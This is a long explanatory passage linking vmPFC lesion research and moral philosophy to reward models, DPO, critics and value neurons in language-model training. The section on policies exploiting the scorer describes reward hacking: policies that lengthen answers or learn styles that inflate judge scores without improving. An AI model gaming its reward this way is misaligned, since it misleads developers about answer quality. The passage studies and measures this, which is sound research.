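*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 people with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Players chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. In some blocks the points became money for the player, in others they became money for an anonymous person, and in the rest they were worth nothing. The blocks with worthless points were there to check whether the player could learn the task at all.

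When vmPFC patients played for the other person, they chose the better symbol 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. They did better than guessing in the other two conditions. They also did better when nobody benefited than when the other person did, a difference that neither comparison group showed. General trouble with learning cannot explain this, because the symbols and odds worked the same way whoever received the money.

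Gueguen and colleagues traced the problem to how much players learned from each result. Their model resembles the learning rule for MJ's bets, but it has separate learning rates for results at least as good as expected and for disappointments. The vmPFC patients learned less from wins for the other person than from wins for nobody, and they learned more from disappointments for the other person than from their own. Even the better symbol fails one time in four, so someone who learns little from its successes and a lot from its failures will often abandon it.

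Healthy people and people with other brain damage chose better when they could win money for themselves than when they played for meaningless points and nobody gained. vmPFC patients did equally well in both conditions, so they were not simply selfish learners. This result fits the idea of a shared currency better than the effort experiment does.

The patients rated their own empathy on a questionnaire, and their scores were similar to everyone else's. In Koenigs and colleagues' sample, the ratings of severely reduced empathy were based on information from relatives and clinicians. A patient may sincerely report caring about other people and still do less for them.

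A third experiment shows how easily the effects of nearby damage can be wrongly attributed to the vmPFC. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence and temporal discounting*, tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC and the area above it. The comparison groups were 17 people with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people. Participants chose between small immediate rewards and larger delayed ones, learned to predict the choices of two strangers, and then chose for themselves again. One stranger was usually more impatient than the participant and the other more patient.

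The usual way to describe impatience is

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ is the delay and $k$ is the person's impatience. With a $k$ of 0.02 per day, £20 in 30 days is worth £12.50 now. With a $k$ of 0.1, it is worth £5.

All the groups learned to predict the strangers' choices, with average accuracies between 78% and 85%. After learning about the impatient stranger, people with medial prefrontal damage shifted their own preferences further towards that stranger's than healthy people did. Su and colleagues mapped the injuries and traced this effect to damage in the area above the vmPFC. They found no link with damage to the vmPFC itself, so the result doesn't show that an injured valuation system leaves people without firm values of their own.

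Before meeting the strangers, the medial prefrontal group and the group with damage elsewhere were also both more impatient than healthy people, by about the same amount. A link between impatience and vmPFC damage appeared only in an exploratory analysis with a looser statistical threshold. Some impatience may follow brain injury in general.

These three experiments have much larger patient groups than earlier work, but they are not independent confirmations. The research teams overlap and draw on patients treated in Oxford, so many of the same people probably took part in more than one. The tasks also involve small sums and strangers, and they measure willingness to help, which is only one part of what people mean by moral values.

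### Injury in childhood

All of these patients had learned right from wrong before their injuries, or at least had plenty of time to do so. People who suffer similar damage as small children are very rare, and the few whom doctors have studied closely seem to be worse off.

Neurologists at the University of Iowa examined two such people as young adults. The first, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, shoplifted, lied constantly and attacked people, and she later neglected her own baby's needs. The second, a man of 23, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He too lied and stole, ran up large debts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt. Both came from stable homes,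 with parents who gave them a lot of attention and siblings who behaved normally.

Like people injured as adults, these two patients had normal general intelligence. But EVR still knew social rules when tested, and these two did badly on the same kinds of task. They came up with few ways of handling a conflict and often missed what a social problem was about. In the moral interview they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of a ten-year-old. The Iowa neurologists had also studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally did not steal or attack others and whose bad decisions mostly hurt themselves.

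A larger comparison at the University of Iowa also suggests that age at injury matters. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) describes how Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to people whose vmPFC damage dated from childhood or adolescence. Some scenarios set the person's own interest against a plain moral rule, such as whether to harm an annoying boss. People with early damage approved of acting in their own interest more often than any other group. Those injured before the age of five approved most often, followed by those injured between eight and 17. People injured as adults and healthy people rarely approved.

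Like the other groups, people with early damage usually approved of acts such as lying to protect others from physical harm, so they were not indifferent to everyone else. Taber-Thomas concluded that they recognise other people's welfare but fail to weigh it properly against their own interest. But telling a helpful lie requires little sacrifice, so these answers do not show how much these patients would give up for anyone.

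These findings suggest that value signals from the vmPFC matter more for learning moral norms than for reciting them later. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and hears a parent object. With a healthy vmPFC, the child comes to associate grabbing with something unpleasant, and after enough of these experiences learns the rule. A child with a damaged vmPFC learns little from the same experiences. An adult who loses the region has already learned the rule and can still state it, much as a trained AI model can keep a habit after the reward that produced it is removed. Gueguen and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support, because adults with vmPFC damage could learn about symbols but learned poorly when the results mattered only to someone else.

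The hypothesis also fits a difference in how people recover from early brain injuries. Young brains often compensate for injury, and children who lose their language areas in infancy usually end up with fairly mild problems. The two Iowa patients had two decades to compensate, but their behaviour grew worse.

But there are too few cases to rule out other explanations. The woman had damage on both sides, including the vmPFC. The man's damage was only on the right and extended well outside the vmPFC, and he may have had a different problem that produced similar behaviour. Both also did badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and the woman had trouble when the rule changed in a card-sorting test. They may have been poor at learning from feedback of every kind, including feedback about moral rules. A child who behaves badly from the age of three also grows up with more conflict,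 fewer friends and sometimes years in institutions, which can affect moral development too. Taber-Thomas and colleagues' finding that earlier injuries had larger effects is harder to dismiss, but it is based on answers to imagined scenarios.

Injuries in adulthood also affect moral judgement, so their effects differ only partly from those of early injuries. Early and late injuries both made people more willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and adults with vmPFC damage also judge attempted murder too leniently. People injured as adults still know moral rules but do not apply all of that knowledge normally.

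### Whether moral judgement has to motivate

Philosophers have used the adults' combination of preserved knowledge and poor conduct to test *motivational internalism*, the old claim that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If a man says he ought to visit his sick father but feels no motivation to go, an internalist will suspect that he does not mean it. *Externalists* think he may well mean it. In their view, people who judge that something is right usually want to do it, but only because most people also care about doing what is right.

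Adina Roskies argued against internalism in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), using patients who had suffered vmPFC damage as adults. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If internalism is true, everyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to some degree to do it.
2. Some vmPFC patients sincerely make such judgements.
3. In at least some of these cases, the patients have no motivation to act accordingly.
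4. Internalism is therefore false.

The argument is valid, and it needs only one genuine case because internalism is a claim about what must be true of everyone. Roskies relied on tests like the moral interview, in which EVR did so well, as evidence that the patients make moral judgements. The patients had also learned what moral words mean before their injuries and still used them correctly. Her evidence that they lack motivation was their conduct and their missing skin responses to emotional pictures.

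Some critics deny that the patients really make moral judgements. The patients may only be reporting what society calls wrong, as an anthropologist can report a people's taboos without sharing them. In *Belief Attribution and the Falsification of Motive Internalism* (2006), Michael Cholbi argued that the evidence is too thin to credit the patients with moral beliefs. People normally decide what others believe by looking at what they do as well as what they say, and these patients' actions conflict with their words. Their leniency towards attempted murder shows that their judgements are not entirely normal, but it doesn't show that these aren't moral judgements, since people can make odd or mistaken ones.

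The reply risks becoming circular. If the only reason to deny that a patient judges sincerely is that the judgement fails to motivate, then nothing could count against internalism. The critic needs an independent sign of insincerity, such as moral answers that the patient cannot explain or gives up as soon as someone objects. The moral interview provides some evidence against insincerity, because it is scored on the reasons people give.

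Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made a more specific objection in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008). They take internalism to be about the judgements people make about themselves in their actual situation, such as "I ought to stop shouting now." In the laboratory tests, patients say what an imaginary person should do. A patient might do this well but never form the corresponding judgement about himself when he is angry with his partner. MJ, who raged for an hour and then wondered why anyone was upset, could be an example. If so, he failed to make the moral judgement, rather than making it and not being moved by it.

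Other critics accept that the patients make moral judgements but deny that these judgements leave them entirely unmotivated. Internalism requires only some motivation, which other motives may outweigh. A patient who behaves badly may still have been weakly motivated to act well, so bad conduct alone does not show that motivation was absent. Nor does a missing skin response to pictures, because skin responses measure arousal, and people do many things they think they should without such arousal.

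Lockwood and colleagues' results favour this second reply. Their vmPFC patients worked less for a stranger than other people did, but they often chose to work, and they usually squeezed hard enough when they did. That looks like weak motivation rather than a complete lack of it. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because nobody asked the patients whether they thought they ought to help. In a proper test, researchers would ask each patient for a moral judgement about the choice in front of them, then measure whether that judgement affected how hard they worked. Even then, a very small effect would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

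Internalists can also retreat to a weaker claim. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that moral judgements motivate people insofar as they are practically rational. Someone whose brain injury prevents her from acting on her own judgements is then no counterexample. But internalists who make this weaker claim accept that an injury can separate judgement from motivation.

### Belief and desire

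The dispute over internalism is closely related to the *Humean view* of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On this view, beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state, and an action requires both. A belief represents how things are, and a person should change it if the facts turn out otherwise. A desire sets a goal, and a person who has one tries to change the facts to match. Believing that there is water in the kitchen will not make someone go there unless she also wants water for something. The thermostat's reading is a simple counterpart of a belief, since it should follow the room's temperature, and its target is a simple counterpart of a desire, since the heater brings the room towards it.

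If moral judgements are beliefs, and beliefs cannot motivate without a separate desire, as the Humean view holds, it is hard to see how moral judgements could always motivate, as internalism claims. Some philosophers deny that moral judgements are beliefs and say that calling something wrong expresses an attitude against it, which already includes a desire. Others reject the Humean view and hold that believing an action to be cruel can by itself motivate a person not to do it. Externalists such as Roskies reject internalism, so they can keep both the Humean view and the idea that moral judgements are beliefs.

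At first, the patients seem to be ideal examples of the Humean view of motivation. EVR knew what people should do but had lost much of his former motivation. In Lockwood and colleagues' experiment, vmPFC patients did less for a stranger even though they understood the task well enough to work normally for themselves.

Other results do not fit such a clean division. If the injury had removed only desires, the patients' moral beliefs should have stayed the same, but their judgements of attempted harm had changed. Feelings may therefore help people work out what is wrong as well as move them to avoid it. The two Iowa patients, who were injured early in life, seem to have lacked moral knowledge as well as concern, which supports the same conclusion. Humeans can accept all of this, because their view allows desires and feelings to affect which beliefs a person forms, as when someone studies a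 subject she loves and ignores one that bores her.

The Humean view is also a claim about kinds of mental state, not about where they are in the brain. A single circuit could carry both a belief and a desire, and a desire could depend on many circuits. The thermostat's reading and its target are different even if one chip stores both, and a fault in that chip could change either or both.

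## Reward model and policy in current training

Chatbot developers already separate values from reasoning during training, when they use a reward model's scores to train the policy. The mathematics of this method explains how training can build the values reflected in those scores into the policy, so that no separate component for them remains.

### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A language model that has already been trained on good example answers writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Suppose a user asks how to keep a cold flat warm cheaply. Answer A recommends leaving the heater on all night, answer B recommends sealing the draughts around the windows, and the person picks B.

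The reward model often starts as a copy of the same language model, with an extra layer that produces a single number for the whole answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into a predicted choice:

$$P(\text{B preferred to A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the formula predicts that 73% of people will pick B. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks B and 1.31 if they pick A. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all the comparisons.

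The reward model's prediction of which answer people will prefer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 1 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 11 and 12, so a score of 2 means only that an answer is better than one scoring 1 for the same prompt, not that it is good. The method also merges many people's values into one number. If half of the people pick A and half pick B, the two answers should end up with equal scores, whether everyone was nearly indifferent or two groups strongly disagreed.

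### Training the policy

The developer next trains the policy to write answers that score well, while holding it near a *reference model*, which is normally the same language model before this stage. Holding it there keeps the policy to the kinds of answer that the reward model can judge accurately. It also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the objective is

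$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away.

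This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the rewards are again 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the two products are $0.6\times e^{1}=1.63$ and $0.4\times e^{2}=2.96$. Dividing each by their sum gives the policy's probabilities, about 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B. With $\beta=0.25$, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller, and the policy nearly always gives answer B.

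| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Policy, $\beta=1$ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.12 |
| Policy, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.78 |

The formula multiplies by the reference model's probability for each answer, so an answer that model would never give keeps a probability of zero however high its reward. The scores can change how often the policy gives each answer, but they can't add answers that the language model couldn't already write.

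A real prompt has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate $Z(x)$, so developers approximate the solution by trial and error, using methods such as PPO.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If the reward and the reference model determine the best policy, then the best policy and the reference model reveal the reward, except for a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared:

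$$r_B-r_A=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}-\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\right]$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the probability of B rose from 0.4 to 0.644, and the logarithm of the ratio 0.644/0.4 is 0.48. The probability of A fell from 0.6 to 0.356, which gives −0.52. The difference between the two logarithms is 1, the original gap between the rewards. With $\beta=0.25$, the difference between the logarithms is 4, and multiplying by 0.25 gives 1 again.

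*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) replaces $r_B-r_A$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with the right-hand side of this equation. The penalty then depends only on the policy and the reference model, so the developer can train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or trial and error. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the implied difference is 0 and the penalty for a choice of B is 0.69. Raising the probability of B to 0.644 lowers the penalty to 0.31. In experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as training with PPO.

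Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the policy network represents both the language model and an implicit reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a similar relation for single tokens, in which the difference between the trained and reference models' scores for a possible next token is proportional to the reward expected after choosing it.

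The implicit reward describes how training changed the policy, and calculating it requires both the policy and the reference model. The same formula would produce a "reward" for a model whose only further training was on weather reports. These results therefore do not show that some part of the policy represents how good an answer is. Researchers can find that out only by examining the network's internal activity.

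### After training

A chatbot normally answers users without its reward model, because the policy's probabilities already reflect the reward model's scores. DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model.

The patients' injury is hard to reproduce in a finished chatbot because the reward model, which held the preferences separately, is already gone. Damaging the reward model halfway through training would do much more harm, since the policy would learn from bad scores from then on. That damage would be more like the injuries the two Iowa patients suffered in early childhood than like EVR's.

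### Testing and reusing the scorer

The separation is still useful while it lasts, because developers can test a reward model before it influences any policy and can use it with more than one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A developer who checks a chatbot only by reading its answers could easily miss such a specific weakness.

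Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers written by one language model. Reward models that did better on the test also tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. So a good reward model can choose well among finished answers from a policy it was not built for.

In training, a reward model's test score did not reliably predict how much the policy improved. Malik and colleagues used PPO with 17 different reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the level of a version trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. But some of the reward models with the highest test scores, which came from Meta's chat version of its Llama models, Llama Instruct, often failed to improve it.

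Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Sharing a base model was not enough in their experiment, where Tulu 3 8B and the 8B version of Llama Instruct both started from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differed only in their later training. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The experiment used only one policy, and every reward model had to split text into tokens in the same way, so the rule may hold less firmly for other model families.

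The reward model is therefore a separate network from the policy, but a developer cannot always swap in a better one. It also inherits abilities from the language model it was built on, including the subject knowledge that it needs to judge answers. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than reward models ten times their size built on other models.

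### When the policy exploits the scorer

A reward model's mistakes have many more chances to do harm in training than in picking the best of 16 answers, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, for example, the policy's answers may grow longer and score higher without getting better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this problem in an artificial setting. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against these imperfect copies. The gold score rose at first but fell with too much optimisation, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked whichever of many answers a copy scored highest.

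For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.5$. The gold score then peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7.4. By the time the divergence reaches about 55, the whole gain has disappeared, although the policy may still be improving according to the reward model it trains on.

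DPO has the same problem even though it removes the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Smaller models were especially likely to rely on simple features such as length. The problem therefore seems to come from learning from limited and imperfect judgements, whether the developer stores what was learned in a reward model or in the policy. Developers can at least test a separate reward model for these mistakes.

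More judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. In a simplified model, where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, they proved that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

Letting the policy move further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to show which of the rarer answers are really better. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$ from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the greatest possible gain by only about 41%.

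They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Developers who rely on people may gain less, because human judgements are less consistent than a gold model's and people's opinions change.

When a task has a checkable answer, developers can avoid using a learned reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for much of the training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name. For maths problems, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 if it did not. No such program exists for judging whether writing is good. DeepSeek warned that a policy becomes more likely to exploit a learned reward model as training continues, and for tasks without a reliable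 reward signal, it limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

Exploitation can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary flaw in the scorer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If a judge is always too generous by the same amount, its scores are higher but their trend doesn't change. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy is learning to raise its score from the training judge rather than to answer better. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, and the test would miss any exploit that works on both judges.

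### Scorers that reason first

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in one pass. A *reasoning reward model* writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) gives the example of RM-R1, which writes a list of criteria and then judges the answers against it. If such models always did better, that would suggest that good evaluation needs reasoning and that a value module would have to include some.

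Judges that can reason in words do not always beat ordinary reward models on benchmarks. The top model in Malik and colleagues' test was an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge that could reason in words, averaged 79.5%. Gemini did much better on maths (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse on factual accuracy and on spotting answers that strayed off topic. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 83.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4o as a judge. Both judges are old by now, and the comparisons are better evidence about specialised training than about reasoning, because the ordinary reward models had learned from large sets of preferences and the judges were general chatbots.

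*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which judges from the same range of sizes, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were used to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. Some judges thought in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A gold judge then rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale used in chess. Larger verdict-only judges produced better policies, and the 14-billion-parameter one produced the best policy overall. Larger thinking judges also tended to produce better policies, but less regularly. The policy trained by the 8-billion-parameter thinking judge was rated 1507, compared with 1451 for the one trained by the 14-billion-parameter thinking judge.

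Reasoning looks more useful in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which concerns tasks that no program can check. Policies trained by judges that did not reason learned to exploit those judges severely. Policies trained by reasoning judges also earned nearly the highest possible scores from those judges, but their scores from a larger gold judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

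The sudden improvement could mean that the policies learned to answer better, or that they learned a style that both judges score highly. The gold judge was a language model, so its scores cannot rule out the second possibility. Human ratings of the answers would be more convincing.

A model can clearly evaluate answers without writing out its reasoning, and for some purposes this works as well or better. It may still need reasoning ability to do so. A one-pass reward model uses what the underlying language model learned about maths, language and the world, and the pass through its many layers may include steps that would count as reasoning if written down. Reasoning judges do better in maths, which suggests that written steps matter most when checking an answer is a long task.

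### Why developers dropped the value function

*Le Critique* (2026) recounts that early chatbot training used a value function, usually called a critic, alongside the reward model to forecast the reward still to come.

One of DeepSeek's reasons for doing without a critic was that it is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ReMax, a method that halved memory use and doubled training speed by removing the critic, with no loss of performance compared with PPO.

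DeepSeek also argued that reward is hard to predict from a partial answer, because a reasoning model may pursue one approach for pages, notice a mistake and start again. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever dismissed this argument as a lack of faith in deep learning.

PPO was also difficult to tune. Its $\lambda$ setting determines how much training relies on the critic's later estimates rather than the final result. On a set of maths problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95, but almost as well at 1.0. This setting matters so much because the answers are long. The weight on the final result shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ with each token, so at 0.95 the weight for a token 200 places before the end is about $0.95^{200}$, or 0.00004. Nearly all of the training signal for that token comes from the critic's estimates. With $\lambda=1$, the final result counts in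 full and the critic provides only a baseline to compare it with.

GRPO gets its baseline from other answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, every token in that answer receives the credit

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If one answer in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the credit is 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every step in an answer gets the same credit, so training reinforces a false start in the correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem, and it discourages a good step in a wrong answer because of what came after it. These errors tend to average out over enough answers, which helps explain why such a crude method works.

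### The return of learned value functions

Critics came back into use in 2026, mainly because training moved towards longer tasks. A coding task may take an agent hundreds of turns, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Hou, Li and colleagues (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) instead made one attempt at each task and trained on it as soon as it finished. With no group to provide a baseline, they used a critic, which they updated twice for each policy update. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their method raised a model's success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. Developers then used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

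*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a critic to a modern version of GRPO on four kinds of model, the largest with 397 billion parameters. The critic raised the average score on all of them, from 76.4 to 80.5 on a 35-billion-parameter model and from 85.1 to 87.3 on the largest, but by only 0.6 points on one of the smallest. When the 35-billion-parameter model trained on single attempts, the methods without a critic improved at first and then got worse, while the method with a critic stayed stable.

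The critic distinguished between failures that single-attempt alternatives to GRPO treat alike. A wrong answer received almost no penalty if the question was hard and the critic had predicted the model would miss it, but a large penalty if the question was easy. Shen and colleagues also used the critic's predictions to choose moderately difficult questions, because the model learns more from these than from questions it always or never gets right.

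These successes depended on more careful training. Shen and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from policies of different strengths, so that it saw enough long answers that turned out to be correct. Both they and Hou and colleagues also adjusted $\lambda$ to the length of each answer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* calculates that their setting leaves about half of the weight on the final result even at the first token of a long answer. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer's command line, also starts training the critic before the policy. A sufficiently bad critic is worse than none, because subtracting its estimates adds noise to the training signal.

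In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) doubt that better training is enough. They trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would succeed from various points in a solution. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between repeated runs. Shan and colleagues explain this with complexity theory. If a widely held conjecture is right, some value functions require more sequential steps than a network of practical size can perform in one pass.

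Shan and colleagues' alternative is a critic that reasons in writing and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Larger versions of the critic were more accurate, and policies trained with it did better in the long run than those trained with an ordinary critic. Even GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it had too little information about the model whose work it was judging. This would be expected from the definition of a value function, since a half-finished proof that is promising for a strong model may be hopeless for a weak one. They therefore give the critic the model's size and recent success rate.

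One-pass critics can be useful even if the theory is right. Shen and colleagues' critics were of this kind, and they improved training. A rough forecast can be good enough for a baseline. Together with the results on reward models, this suggests that reasoning helps more with forecasting how an unfinished piece of reasoning will end than with judging many kinds of finished answers.

Using a critic as a baseline is also safer than using it as a reward. A baseline changes how much the policy learns from each attempt but not, on average, what the policy is trained to do. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic trained on maths and used its estimates as the only reward. The policy at first did better than one trained with PPO on correct answers, but then lost the gain, evidently because it had learned to exploit the estimates. Reducing the estimates to yes or no prevented the decline, and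 the policy matched ordinary PPO.

Critics are in use again, but Shen and colleagues still described GRPO and similar methods as widely used in October 2026. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which covers more than 1,200 training runs, found that methods with a critic had an advantage on longer and more complex tasks. For agents using a command line, PPO with 128 attempts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 hours of computing on one high-end chip, compared with 342 for GRPO. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other.

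Some of these critics could not guide a model in use. In *Le Critique* and *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the critic can use a reference solution that the policy does not receive, which makes its forecasts more accurate. Developers can allow this because the policy does not need the critic after training, when no reference solution is available for a user's new question.

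## Value signals inside trained language models

After developers discard the critic, the remaining policy may still contain something similar. A model that can tell whether its approach is working should solve more problems, so training could produce an estimate of success in the language model without anyone building a part for it. Researchers could then damage that estimate, much as an injury damages part of a brain, and test which abilities remain.

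Xu and colleagues tried this with the value neurons they found in several small open models. They define value as the chance that a model will reach a correct answer if it continues from where it is. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a half-finished solution that the model would complete correctly seven times in ten has a value of 0.7. A model could estimate this value perfectly while helping a user commit fraud, because it has nothing to do with moral values.

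### Finding the neurons with a probe

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it processes. This list is called the *hidden state* or *residual stream*, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Xu and colleagues call each number in the list a neuron. To find which neurons carry information about value, they trained a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the list at one layer and predicts the value.

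If $V_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens of an answer, $T$ is the length of the answer and $r$ is the final reward, the probe's penalty is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})^2+(r-V_T)^2$$

leaving out a discount factor of almost exactly 1. Suppose the probe predicts 0.5 before a two-token answer, 0.6 after the first token and 0.9 after the second, and the answer is correct. The penalty is $0.01+0.09+0.01=0.11$. To keep it low over many answers, the probe has to anticipate the result early and avoid sudden jumps.

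The researchers then removed the probe's weakest connections to the numbers. Its predictions were about as accurate with 1% of the numbers as with all of them, and that 1% are the value neurons.

The predictions are only moderately good. The standard measure is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Asking the model how confident it was averaged 0.52, and using the length of the question averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted correctness better than the value neurons did on both benchmarks. By the end of an answer, when the model's work was available, the score was mostly above 0.8.

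Reinforcement learning does not seem to create the signal. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. The published overlap figures imply that the base model shared roughly 44% of its value neurons with each version, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Sutskever had left open whether pre-training might supply what the man with the socks had lost. Pre-training apparently supplies a good part of it for this narrow kind of value.

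### Switching the neurons off

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. They set the value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and the same number chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network.

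| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off | Wanda's choice off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Another comparison used neurons that a similar probe had picked for predicting the next token. Switching those off left average accuracy at 76.4%, so not every set of neurons chosen by a probe is this important.

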